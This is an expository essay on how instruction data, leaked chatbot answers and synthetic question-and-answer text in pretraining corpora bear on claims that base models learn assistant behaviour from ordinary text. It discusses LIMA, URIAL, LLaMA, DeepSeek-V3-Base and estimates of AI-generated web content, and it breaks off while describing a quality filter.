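# Instruction and chat data in pretraining, and what it does to claims about base models

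## Base models, instruction tuning and the claim about small tuning sets

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers turn such a network into a chatbot in stages. The longest stage, pretraining, uses trillions of tokens of text and produces a *base model*, which continues whatever text a user types in. A much shorter stage, instruction tuning, then trains the base model to answer requests instead of continuing them. From 2023 on, researchers reported that instruction tuning could work with a thousand examples or even fewer. Many readers concluded that base models must already have learned to act as assistants from ordinary web pages, books and code. That conclusion depends on the pretraining data, which for many recent base models includes chatbot answers, question-and-answer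 text that another model wrote, or whole instruction datasets.

### From continuing text to answering requests

In pretraining, the network processes a document $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and adjusts its weights $\theta$ to lower

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

which is small when the network gave a high probability to each token that in fact came next. The objective is the same for a poem, a bug report and a page where one person asks for help and another gives it.

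Towards the end of pretraining, developers often switch to a smaller and more selective data mix, usually while the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) falls towards zero. This stage is called *midtraining*, though Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, point out that the term has no standard definition. They also note that the mix often includes instruction-formatted data alongside code and mathematics. Developers differ on whether midtraining is part of making the base model. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model family, includes it, along with its instruction-following data. The coding-model company Poolside, in its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), uses "mid-training" for a stage that comes after the base model and consists of roughly 60 billion tokens of instruction data.

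*Position* (2025), a position paper on how to test base models for reasoning, reserves the term "base model" for models that have had no training after pretraining. In practice, the term means the model that a developer releases at the end of pretraining, before any stage that the developer *labels* instruction tuning or reinforcement learning (training in which the model's own outputs earn rewards). That definition does not restrict what the pretraining text may contain. Some developers that use a midtraining stage also publish a *first-stage checkpoint*, which is the model at the end of the main run, before midtraining.

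Instruction tuning continues the training on *instruction data*, text that pairs a request or question with a response. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, define it as lowering, on average over all pairs of a request $q$ and its response $r$, the quantity

$$-\log p_\theta(r \mid q).$$

Instruction tuning uses the same next-token loss as pretraining (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The data is different, and developers mask out the tokens of the request so that the model learns to predict only responses.

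The pairs also go into a fixed layout, the *chat template*, which marks the user's and the assistant's parts of the text. In the common design Lambert describes, each message starts with a special token and a role name (system, user or assistant), followed by the message itself and another special token that closes it. To get an answer, the chat software wraps the user's message in this layout and adds the opening of an empty assistant message. The tuned model is still continuing text, but the most likely continuation of an empty assistant message is now an answer followed by the closing token, at which the software stops.

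Hewitt and colleagues use the example request "Give me a recipe for tiramisu". For a model that only continues text, the right next line depends on the kind of page the request comes from. "Give me a recipe for cake" is a good guess, because people write lists of requests. An assistant gives the recipe and stops. Actual base models tend to be messier than either. Lambert shows Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base completing "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name, then continuing with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, also gave the right name, along with the dates of the presidency, in two sentences.

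### The hypothesis and the inference people draw from it

Examples like that one may suggest that tuning adds very little. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned a large base model on just 1,000 examples in *LIMA*, and called this idea the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. They wrote, "A model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining". In their view, alignment, their word for the later stages, only teaches the model which of the formats it has already learned to use with users. If this is right, they argued, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a base model.

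Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that nobody had defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or a "subdistribution of formats", and they propose a measurable version of the hypothesis. Let $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least $\delta$ on task $T$ given access to the weights $\theta$. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that, for many tasks that are hard without a model, $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is small even at a high $\delta$. One of their programs, 4,358 bits long, raises the score of the first-stage checkpoint of Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They decline to set a threshold for "superficial", since there seems to be no principled way to choose one.

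Lambert rejects the hypothesis for a different reason. A few thousand examples can move a model a long way on chat evaluations, he argues, but reinforcement learning on mathematics problems produces long chains of reasoning and higher scores across many reasoning tests, which is hardly superficial. His quarrel is with how much the later stages add. One can set it aside and still have a problem with the other half of the hypothesis, the half about pretraining, because of an inference that people tend to build on it:

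1. A small tuning set turns a base model into an assistant.
2. The base model had no instruction training before that.
3. So ordinary text had already taught it the behaviour, and the tuning set merely brought it out.

Instruction data in pretraining goes after the second premise. Suppose a pretraining document consists of a question $q$ followed by a response $r$. By the chain rule of probability, the pretraining loss on it is

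$$-\log p_\theta(q, r) = -\log p_\theta(q) \;-\; \log p_\theta(r \mid q).$$

Instruction tuning minimises exactly the last term. A base model trained on such documents has therefore already been instruction-tuned on them, with some added practice at predicting questions and usually without the chat template, though sometimes part of the template is there too. According to the *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025), that model's pretraining data, including question-answering data, already contained the special token that its chat template would later use, which gave the model "certain chat capabilities" before tuning. Poolside left the embeddings of its chat tokens at random values until after pretraining, but 1.4% of the pretraining mix for Laguna XS.2 was still "instruction-like". That is over 400 billion tokens in a run of more than 30 trillion, compared with about 750,000 in the tuning set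 of Zhou and colleagues.

Hewitt and colleagues, who study how little tuning a model needs, write that their own results would be less surprising if developers had already instruction-tuned the models during pretraining.

### The missing comparison

It helps to write the problem down. Let $G$ be ordinary text, $I$ the instruction data in pretraining, and $S$ the small tuning set. Let $A(\text{pretraining}, \text{tuning})$ be how well the resulting model behaves as an assistant, on whatever measure one prefers. A study that tunes a recent base model on a thousand examples observes

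$$A(G+I,\; S),$$

while the claim that ordinary text taught the behaviour is about

$$A(G,\; S).$$

The gap between the two is what $I$ contributes, and choosing $S$ carefully won't reveal it. Testing the base model before tuning doesn't settle the matter either. If $A(G+I, \varnothing)$ is low, $I$ may still have taught the model how responses go with requests, with the tuning set needed only to make responses likely. If it is high, a model trained on $G$ alone might have done the same. Measuring the gap requires a second pretraining run without $I$, or at least a base model whose developers can show that $I$ was close to empty.

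None of this refutes the hypothesis as Zhou and colleagues worded it. They said "during pretraining", and $I$ is part of pretraining. A model that learned to answer requests from 400 billion tokens of instruction-like text still learned to do so before tuning, which fits the literal claim and may even make it easier to satisfy. The presence of such text casts doubt only on the reading that the model learned the behaviour *from ordinary text*.

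In the formal version of the hypothesis, $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ depends only on the weights, not on how they were produced. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also measured how it changes with more training of the relevant kind. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about $2.5 \times 10^7$ bits to reach its best score on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions. For the fully tuned version, programs longer than $10^4$ bits hardly improved the score. The developers' tuning data included training data for IFEval, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues say could explain part of the drop. Full post-training involves much more instruction training than a percent or two of instruction data in pretraining. But it is clear enough that the more instruction training is already in $\theta$, the smaller the $S$ needed to get the same result, so a small $S$ is weak evidence about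 $G$.

The gap could turn out to be small in practice. Liu and colleagues ran a version of the comparison with models of up to a billion parameters. They pretrained the models on C4, a cleaned web crawl, and then tuned them on the LIMA examples. In one arm, they also mixed in 5% of FLAN, a collection of academic language tasks phrased as instructions, over roughly the last third of pretraining. At the largest size, the loss on held-out LIMA text was practically identical with and without FLAN, at 3.316. This gives some support to the ordinary-text reading, but I don't think it settles the question, because the loss averages over every token and a handful of early tokens may determine whether a model answers at all.

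### Four routes into pretraining

How much damage $I$ does to the inference also depends on what kind of text it is and how it got there.

People were answering each other's questions online long before chatbots existed. Zhou and colleagues found that answers on Stack Exchange and wikiHow were close enough in style to a helpful assistant's that they could be collected automatically, with some filtering. These pages pair a request with a response, so they count as $I$. But someone who says that ordinary text teaches assistant behaviour probably has such pages in mind, so finding them in a corpus narrows the claim more than it undermines it. The behaviour would then come from text in which people help each other, rather than from web text in general.

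Leaked assistant text is harder to reconcile with the claim. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, people have posted chatbot output across the web, and crawlers collect it without any developer deciding that they should. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's davinci-002 as a relatively "clean" base model for this reason, and warns that nobody can rule out that more recent models such as Llama or Mistral were trained on other models' outputs. Leaked text can carry an assistant's persona as well as its answers, including its offers of further help and polite refusals.

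Developers also use language models to rewrite web pages, sometimes as questions and answers, so that the facts come from the human original and the form from the model. Poolside's report describes on the order of a trillion tokens of rewritten documents. Other pipelines, some of which generate questions and answers grounded in a source text, add around a hundred billion, and another group that includes multi-turn chats about code adds around ten billion. Most rewriting need not produce anything like a conversation. But the published mix lists synthetic and code-related text (25.4%) separately from instruction-like data, so the 1.4% listed for instruction-like data is probably a minimum.

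Finally, developers deliberately put instruction datasets into pretraining. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, note that developers "rarely" state in public reports whether they did this, and released one model trained with such data and one without. *It's All Training* (2026) describes the extreme case, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens of synthetic text, mostly questions with reasoning and answers, built from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and some smaller sources. Models trained on it follow instructions without a tuning stage. Two models of the same design, one trained on Wikipedia text and the other on text from PDF files, could not produce valid multiple-choice answers until they were tuned. In the notation above, the synthetic corpus is nearly all $I$ and $S$ is empty, so the models trained on it are base models by the usual definition.

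All four routes differ from *test-set contamination*, where a benchmark's own questions or answers end up in the training data. GSM8K illustrates the difference because it has both training and test problems. Li and colleagues cite an earlier report that some models appear to have been pretrained on GSM8K's training data, or even its test data, without their developers saying so. The training problems are instruction data, and they teach a model the form of the test questions. Including the test problems is contamination, and it makes the score a measure of recall. A developer can delete every document that overlaps with a test and leave all the instruction data in place, so a base model may still have trained on thousands of requests like the tiramisu one.

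## LIMA and URIAL: what the early base models had read

The inference that base models learn to answer like assistants from ordinary text, because so little tuning is needed to bring this out, grew out of 2023 work on base models that are now old. Zhou and colleagues tuned the first of these models, LIMA, on 1,000 examples. Later that year, *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) introduced URIAL, a method that uses a fixed prompt and no tuning to get base models to answer like assistants. The chatbots in both papers' comparisons are obsolete, but the base models still matter because Meta trained most of them on text that almost entirely predates OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

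### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues started from LLaMA 65B, the largest of Meta's first LLaMA models. Three quarters of their examples came from websites: 400 questions and answers from the Stack Exchange forums, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, and 150 pieces from a Reddit forum where users write fiction in response to prompts. They wrote another 200 themselves, in the voice of an assistant that acknowledges the question and then answers it. The last 50 came from Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of academic language tasks.

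The team selected the web examples heavily. From Stack Exchange, they took only the top answers to high-scoring questions, and only those that scored at least 10. They dropped answers that were too short or too long, used the first person, or mentioned other answers. For wikiHow, they used the title as the request and the article as the response, changing "This article" to "The following answer". They chose the Reddit examples by hand because jokes often get the most votes there.

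They then showed crowd workers 300 new requests, each with LIMA's answer next to another system's, and asked which was better. LIMA won or tied in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. The workers also tended to prefer LIMA to a version of LLaMA 65B that the team had tuned on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 machine-generated examples. Zhou and colleagues read 50 of LIMA's answers and judged half excellent and six failures.

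To find out what made the small set work, Zhou and colleagues tuned the 7B LLaMA on various sets of 2,000 examples and had ChatGPT grade the answers for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 6. The model tuned on filtered Stack Exchange answers scored half a point higher than the one tuned on unfiltered answers. It also outscored the one tuned on wikiHow articles, which are well written but all respond to "how to" requests. They attribute the difference from wikiHow to the diversity of Stack Exchange requests, but concede that the two sites may differ in other ways. Using up to sixteen times as much data of the same kind did not help.

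These smaller runs are in one respect better evidence than LIMA itself about where assistant behaviour comes from, because a tuning set drawn only from Stack Exchange contains nothing written in the role of an assistant. The half-point gap also shows that the selection of answers contributed to the result. The forums contain many answers that would suit an assistant and others that would not, and the model learned from the filtered set which kind to produce.

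LIMA did worse in conversation, failing to follow a request within three turns in 6 of 10 live chats. After the team added 30 example dialogues to the tuning set, the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Zhou and colleagues took such a large improvement from so few examples as a sign that the ability came from pretraining. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't show which pretraining text was responsible. The team had adapted 20 of the 30 dialogues from Stack Exchange comment threads.

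The human comparison did not include the untuned LLaMA 65B, so it can't show how much the 1,000 examples added. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) remarked in passing in *LLaMA* that the untuned model could already follow basic instructions. The samples they printed mostly continue text that already looks like a document, such as the opening line of a recommendation letter for a dragon feeder. Brief tuning on instruction data raised the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 63.4% to 68.9%.

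In their pretraining experiment, Liu and colleagues found practically the same loss on held-out LIMA text with and without instruction data. But as Zhou and colleagues kept tuning LIMA, it got worse at predicting held-out Stack Exchange answers while its own answers got better, so they had to choose the final version by looking at what it wrote. Equal losses are therefore weak evidence that two models would answer requests equally well.

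### A prompt instead of tuning

Lin and colleagues put the same text in front of every request and did not change the model's weights. The text opens with a description of a helpful, respectful and honest assistant, taken from Llama 2-Chat, Meta's tuned version of Llama 2. Three requests with example answers follow, under the headings "Query" and "Answer", so the base model only has to continue the pattern to answer a new request. The prefix is 1,011 tokens long. The example answers are modelled on the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4, with greetings, numbered lists and friendly closing lines. In one of them, the assistant refuses to help torture a friend who stole some money.

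They tried this on Llama-2-7b, Llama-2-70b and Mistral-7b. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the answers to 1,000 requests on six qualities, including helpfulness and safety, each on a scale of 1 to 5. The "bare template" below marks where the request ends and the answer starts, but gives no examples.

| Base model | Bare template | URIAL prompt | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
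| Mistral-7b | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70b | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

For the models with the two larger scores in the URIAL column, a prompt did better than the developer's own tuning. Llama 2's tuning was extensive, with 27,540 examples for instruction tuning followed by reinforcement learning based on more than a million human judgements of which answer was better (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). Lin and colleagues still don't recommend the prompt for everything, and expect that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may need tuning.

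With the bare template, Llama-2-70b was better at answering requests than at refusing them, which the averages don't show. It scored a mediocre 3.70 for helpfulness but only 1.50 for safety, close to the minimum. The URIAL prompt raised these scores to 4.72 and 4.96. So the base model could answer many requests tolerably once the template marked where an answer should go, but its caution came with the prompt. The style of the examples also mattered a lot. When Lin and colleagues gave Llama-2-7b examples with short, plain answers and no description of an assistant, it averaged just 3.18.

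### Comparing base and tuned models token by token

The same study includes a measurement that people often cite as direct evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis. It works like this:

1. Give the tuned model a request $q$ and let it write an answer $o_1, \dots, o_n$, always taking the most probable token.
2. At each position $t$, give the base model the request together with the tuned model's answer so far, $o_1, \dots, o_{t-1}$.
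3. Sort the base model's candidates for the next token by probability, and find the rank $\eta_t$ of the token $o_t$ that the tuned model chose.
4. Call the position *unshifted* if $\eta_t = 1$, *marginal* if $\eta_t$ is 2 or 3, and *shifted* if it is higher.

Between Llama-2-7b and its chat version, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal and 7.8% were shifted. Lin and colleagues found similarly low shares of shifted positions when they compared Llama-2-7b with Vicuna, another model tuned from it, and Mistral-7b with Mistral-7b-Instruct. When asked for the smallest breed of dog, the Llama chat model produced "Chihuahua" at an unshifted position. Shifted tokens, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" and "sorry", mostly concerned style or safety.

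This is good evidence that the base model had learned about the Chihuahua. It is much weaker evidence that the base model was nearly an assistant, because step 2 gives it, at every position, a correct beginning that the tuned model wrote. The comparison therefore doesn't show what the base model would have written from its own beginning. The shifts are also concentrated near the start of the answer, where the first few tokens largely determine what kind of text follows. At 7.8%, an answer of 250 tokens contains about 20 places where the base model would probably have chosen a different token, and an early difference can turn a recipe into a list of further requests. Lin and colleagues report that base models generating text on their own repeat the question, make up new ones or add background instead of answering.

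Lake, Choi and Durrett's *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* looks at whole answers. It found that a tuned model tends to give one longer response covering information that the base model spreads over several, and that tuning also suppresses irrelevant and unhelpful content. These findings fit the idea that the substance was there before tuning, but they also suggest that tuning changes more than an answer's greeting.

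Neither comparison can show where the base model got its abilities. If developers had put a million chatbot conversations into pretraining, the base and tuned models would agree more often, and the hypothesis would seem better supported. The list of shifted tokens hints that Llama 2's pretraining data contained few such conversations. A model would pick up polite openings and apologies from leaked ChatGPT answers, but the Llama 2 base model ranked them low. This is weak evidence by itself, but the dates of the corpora support the same conclusion.

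### What LLaMA and Llama 2 trained on

Touvron and colleagues list the sources of LLaMA's pretraining data in more detail than most developers do today. The 65B model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens:

| Source | Share | Approximate tokens | Date of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 67% | 938 billion | 2017–2020 |
| C4 (web pages) | 15% | 210 billion | dataset published by 2020 |
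| GitHub | 4.5% | 63 billion | not given |
| Wikipedia | 4.5% | 63 billion | June–August 2022 |
| Books | 4.5% | 63 billion | not given |
| arXiv (scientific papers) | 2.5% | 35 billion | not given |
| Stack Exchange | 2% | 28 billion | not given |

The web pages, where leaked assistant text would normally turn up, are at least two years older than ChatGPT. Books are unlikely to contain it. The remaining 9% of the mix, from GitHub, arXiv and Stack Exchange, is undated. Since the LLaMA paper came out in February 2023, a late download of Stack Exchange could in principle have included a few weeks of ChatGPT answers, but it is hard to see how those could account for LIMA's result.

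None of the listed sources is an instruction dataset either. Touvron and colleagues mention instruction data only for a separate tuning experiment, which raised the MMLU score. Some instruction datasets may have entered through GitHub files, which were filtered by licence and file quality. But nothing suggests that anyone added such data on purpose, and the listed sources sum to 100%, so a separate instruction source is unlikely.

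Llama 2's pretraining data is less well documented. Touvron and colleagues describe it as 2 trillion tokens from "publicly available sources", with extra weight on the most factual ones, and give no breakdown. They state a cutoff of September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release. The cutoff matters because Meta trained the models between January and July 2023, when ChatGPT's answers were already spreading across the web. If the cutoff held for all sources, leaked ChatGPT text can't explain URIAL's results with Llama 2.

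Llama 2's pretraining data might include instruction data added on purpose. Large public instruction datasets existed before the data's September 2022 cutoff, and Touvron and colleagues don't say whether they used any in pretraining. They did search the corpus for passages from their benchmarks, and concluded that overlap had raised scores on HellaSwag and the humanities part of MMLU, but that search would not reveal instruction data in general. Hewitt and colleagues, who later tuned Llama-2-7B on LIMA's responses without the requests, cautioned that they had "no guarantee" against intentional instruction tuning during its pretraining.

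Lin and colleagues write that none of their three base models was "tuned with any instruction data", by which they mean that no such tuning came after pretraining. This doesn't establish that Llama 2 was pretrained only on ordinary text. The evidence is weaker still for Mistral-7b, because the dates of Meta's corpora can't be used as evidence of what it had read. Mistral-7b is also the model with which URIAL most clearly beat a developer's tuning. LIMA, the older study, therefore has the better-documented baseline.

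### The same forums in pretraining and tuning

LLaMA's developers added a separate copy of the 28 largest Stack Exchange sites to its pretraining data. They removed the HTML and sorted the answers to each question from highest to lowest score, so the top-scoring answer came right after the question. Each of LIMA's 400 Stack Exchange examples likewise pairs a question with its top-scoring answer.

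LLaMA may well have already trained on some of those examples. The overlap is probably far from complete, because Zhou and colleagues sampled from more than 170 forums and balanced the large and small ones. But ordinary web crawls also pick up pages from forums, wikiHow and Reddit, even though LLaMA's list of sources doesn't name the last two separately. Only the 200 examples the team wrote were certain to be new to the model.

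LIMA's use of familiar websites is legitimate. The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that tuning picks out one of the formats a model has already learned, and examples from such websites are a natural way to do that. But this choice limits what LIMA can show. The 600 examples from Stack Exchange and wikiHow mostly trained the model to write like the better pages of those two sites. Success there is little evidence of how a model would do if it had never trained on pages where one person asks a question and another answers it.

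### Whether forum answers are ordinary text

A Stack Exchange page has the form of instruction data because it pairs a request with a response. LLaMA was trained on 28 billion tokens from Stack Exchange, about 37,000 times as many as LIMA's tuning set contains. Some of those tokens are questions and lower-ranked answers, but even a tenth of the total would be thousands of times the size of LIMA's set.

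There is also a good case for calling such pages ordinary. People wrote them for other people, mostly long before anyone was training chatbots, and a broad crawl of the web will contain them even if a developer doesn't look for them. Touvron and colleagues describe Stack Exchange as a source of high-quality questions and answers on many subjects. They don't mention teaching the model to answer requests, although sorting the answers by score would have helped with that.

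The disagreement is partly about which claim one wants to defend. Someone may want to say that no chatbot had to teach LLaMA how to answer, and that nobody had to train it on a purpose-made instruction dataset first. LIMA supports this well. Someone else may want to say that predicting *any* large body of text would have been enough, with or without questions and answers in it. LIMA provides no evidence for that. In the notation used earlier, with $I_{\text{human}}$ for request-and-response pages that people wrote for each other, the study observed

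$$A(G + I_{\text{human}},\; S)$$

and not $A(G, S)$.

Testing the stronger claim would require training a second LLaMA without $I_{\text{human}}$. Leaving out the Stack Exchange copy would be easy, but the rest of the web is full of FAQs, advice columns, interviews and exam papers, and an experimenter would have to decide which of them count. A corpus without any of these would not be very ordinary either. This is a reason to say which kinds of text a base model had available rather than rely heavily on the phrase "ordinary text".

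LLaMA's strengths and weaknesses match the kinds of text in its pretraining data fairly well. A model can learn from forum pages to give a full, relevant answer to a single question, and LIMA was good at that from the start. Forum pages contain few refusals in an assistant's voice and few long exchanges with a single patient helper. After tuning on a set that included 13 refusals or partial refusals, LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive requests. It needed the 30 extra dialogues before it could hold a conversation reliably. URIAL's prompt also supplied the greetings and the caution. The most plausible account is that these models learned to answer questions during pretraining on human writing, and that a small tuning set or prompt added most of the assistant's manner.

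That account doesn't necessarily apply to later base models. Vergara-Browne and colleagues, who treat small datasets and prompts as different kinds of short program that adapt a model, ran their experiments on SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 rather than on LLaMA. Olmo 3's developers deliberately put instruction data into midtraining, and any recent web crawl can contain years of chatbot answers. A thousand examples may work as well or better on such a model, but the result would no longer show that human writing had been enough.

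## DeepSeek-V3-Base: chatbot answers collected by web crawling

Almost all of LLaMA's web text was older than ChatGPT. Developers who crawl the web today also collect chatbot answers, but few of them discuss this. DeepSeek, a company based in Hangzhou, is an exception. It released DeepSeek-V3-Base in December 2024 and soon afterwards used it to build R1, a model trained to reason through mathematics and coding problems. The peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, published in September 2025, includes a short account of the base model's training data.

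### DeepSeek's account

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek pretrained V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens, using only plain web pages and e-books and adding no synthetic data. It also reports that some pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", which may have passed on knowledge from OpenAI's models indirectly. DeepSeek denies deliberately adding OpenAI output during midtraining, where the data also came from web crawling.

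By this account, V3-Base was trained on leaked assistant text, but DeepSeek didn't deliberately add instruction data. "A significant number" could mean anything from thousands of answers to hundreds of millions, and DeepSeek doesn't explain how it noticed them or whether it tried to remove any. Outsiders can't easily check the rest of this account. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, which scores the company's disclosures, gives it zero for data acquisition, partly because DeepSeek doesn't separate data it crawled from data it took from existing datasets. Stanford CRFM also quotes a DeepSeek policy page that mentions licensed data from third parties. The licences may cover the e-books, or data used only for other models.

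### Why it matters for R1-Zero

DeepSeek built a version of R1, called R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3-Base, with no instruction tuning in between. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. Answer $i$ earned a reward $r_i$ for a correct result and for putting the reasoning and the result inside the right tags. Training then made the answer more or less likely according to

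$$a_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}.$$

DeepSeek gave the model no worked solutions at this stage. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It wrote longer answers and revisited its own steps more often, in one case after writing "Wait, wait" and mentioning an "aha moment". DeepSeek calls this self-evolution and stresses that it never explicitly taught the model how to reason.

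The formula shows how much this depends on the base model. If all 16 answers are wrong, none of them stands out for correctness, and the model can learn only about the tags. A question that the model answers correctly 15.6% of the time will produce at least one correct answer in 16 attempts with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.156)^{16} \approx 0.93.$$

For a question the model gets right once in a thousand attempts, the figure is under 2%. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who refereed the paper, makes much the same point in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, saying that the model gets no learning signal without a correct guess. DeepSeek agrees that the starting point mattered, writing that the mathematics and code in the pretraining data had exposed V3-Base to a lot of "reasoning trace data", so the model could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement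 learning to select from.

DeepSeek doesn't say how many of those traces came from chatbots. If many did, reinforcement learning may have amplified a way of working through problems that V3-Base had picked up from OpenAI's models. Researchers who later sampled V3-Base found that it rarely answered questions when prompted without a template, but that it wrote some "Aha" passages even before reinforcement learning. R1-Zero was given a template from the start, which describes a conversation where a user asks a question and an assistant thinks before answering. A base model could have learned what such a conversation looks like from leaked chatbot text, among other places.

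Collecting chatbot answers by web crawling is different from what DeepSeek was accused of in January 2025, when media reports claimed that OpenAI researchers suspected it of training R1 on their models' outputs. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek told the referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the base model, like most others, would have taken in whatever AI-generated text was already on the web. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found this rebuttal about as convincing as anything a publication could offer. Lewis Tunstall, a referee from the AI company Hugging Face, couldn't be completely sure, but thought that other laboratories' replications showed that reinforcement learning is enough for very high performance.

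The replications make deliberate copying less necessary as an explanation, but they are much weaker evidence against leakage, since a replication that starts from another recent base model probably relies on much of the same web data. The comparison between V3-Base and R1-Zero still shows that reinforcement learning produced a very large gain without any worked examples *after* pretraining. Supporting the stronger claim that the reasoning strategies appeared without another model's answers to imitate would require a base model that hadn't trained on such answers.

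R1-Zero was not a very good assistant, though. It scored 46.6 on IFEval, the test of checkable instructions. To make R1, DeepSeek first tuned V3-Base on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. The resulting model scored 71.7 on IFEval but only 59.0 on AIME. This looks like another case of a small tuning set bringing out assistant behavior, but unlike LLaMA, V3-Base had already trained on an unknown number of assistant answers.

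### From the chat window to the crawl

Chatbot answers get into web crawls because users paste them into forum threads, post transcripts and publish generated articles. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) measures AI-generated text on social media, using a detector on Medium, Quora and Reddit posts from January 2022 to October 2024. On Medium, the share of flagged posts stayed around 1.8%, the detector's false-positive rate, until November 2022 and rose rapidly from December. It also rose on Quora, possibly because Quora launched its own chatbot platform, Poe, in 2023.

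Quora is the more relevant site here because a generated answer posted under a question has the form of instruction data. A generated blog article usually appears without the prompt that produced it, so training on it teaches a model less about how to answer.

Crawlers then copy whatever is publicly accessible. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe a 15-trillion-token corpus made from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. A longer web version, Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, reports how often seven expressions typical of ChatGPT occur in each snapshot, among them "delve", "rich tapestry", "certainly!" and "as a large language model". Their frequency was roughly constant until the spring 2023 snapshot, then rose steeply. People use most of these expressions too, and many chatbot answers contain none of them, so the trend doesn't show how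 much of the corpus chatbots wrote.

The FineWeb team also tested whether newer snapshots made worse training data. They trained two models of 1.8 billion parameters on each snapshot, 192 models in all, using 27 billion tokens per model. Models trained on the last few snapshots did well on the team's benchmarks, and Hugging Face concluded that synthetic text did not seem to do drastic harm, at least in small training runs. The snapshots differ in many other ways, so the experiment can't show that chatbot text helped. The team did not test whether models trained on newer snapshots were more likely to answer requests, which would have been a more direct test of leakage.

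Counts of AI-typical words also go out of date, presumably because newer chatbots write differently. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, tracked a longer list of these words in pages published since ChatGPT's release. The words were barely more frequent in early 2026 than in early 2024, at about 26 per 10,000 words. Over the same two years, the share of .com pages that an AI detector flagged rose from 3.8% to 9.4%, and em dashes became twice as common.

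### How much of the web is AI-generated

In a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater and colleagues ran 490,000 randomly sampled English pages from Common Crawl through Open Pangram, an open detector of AI-generated text. In July 2026, it flagged 10% of pages. Most pages in a snapshot are not new, and the share was 35% among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. Pew notes, though, that only 10% to 15% of pages have a machine-readable date.

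Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, report much higher figures. They sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 snapshots, used Open Pangram together with a second detector on English pages, and corrected for both detectors' errors. They measured false positives on snapshots from before 2022, where nearly everything a detector flags must be human writing, and missed detections on text known to be AI-generated. They estimate that about 24% of all pages and 33% of English-only pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

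Missed pages can't explain the whole difference. If a detector flags a share $f$ of pages, catches a share $s$ of the AI-generated ones and wrongly flags a share $u$ of the human ones, the true share is

$$p = \frac{f - u}{s - u}.$$

Open Pangram caught 72.5% of fully generated English text in Visokay and colleagues' tests. Using that rate for $s$, with $f = 0.10$ and $u = 0.01$, gives a $p$ of only about 13%. But the two teams set the detector's threshold differently, and Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. Their 33% also includes human writing edited with AI. Figures for "AI-generated text on the web" differ by a factor of three depending on the definition used.

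For DeepSeek-V3-Base, the relevant years are 2023 and 2024. Bestvater and colleagues' detector flagged 4.7% of .com pages in the second half of 2024, of which about one percentage point was probably false positives. Visokay and colleagues put the share of .com pages at 7.0% early that year. They also estimate that the share for the whole web grew by 8.1 percentage points a year from January 2025 to August 2026, which implies roughly 11% in January 2025, a month after V3-Base came out. These figures make DeepSeek's remark about finding many OpenAI answers entirely believable. But even before filtering, a corpus made from many years of snapshots would contain a smaller share than the newest snapshot.

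### What quality filters keep

Developers discard most of what they crawl, and the usual worry is that their filters prefer the tidy style of a chatbot. There is a good reason to suspect this of one popular filter. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The developers collect examples of "good" text from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic instruction dataset, and from highly rated answers on a Reddit forum for simple explanations.
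2. They take random web pages as examples of ordinary text.
3. They train a small classifier to tell the two apart.
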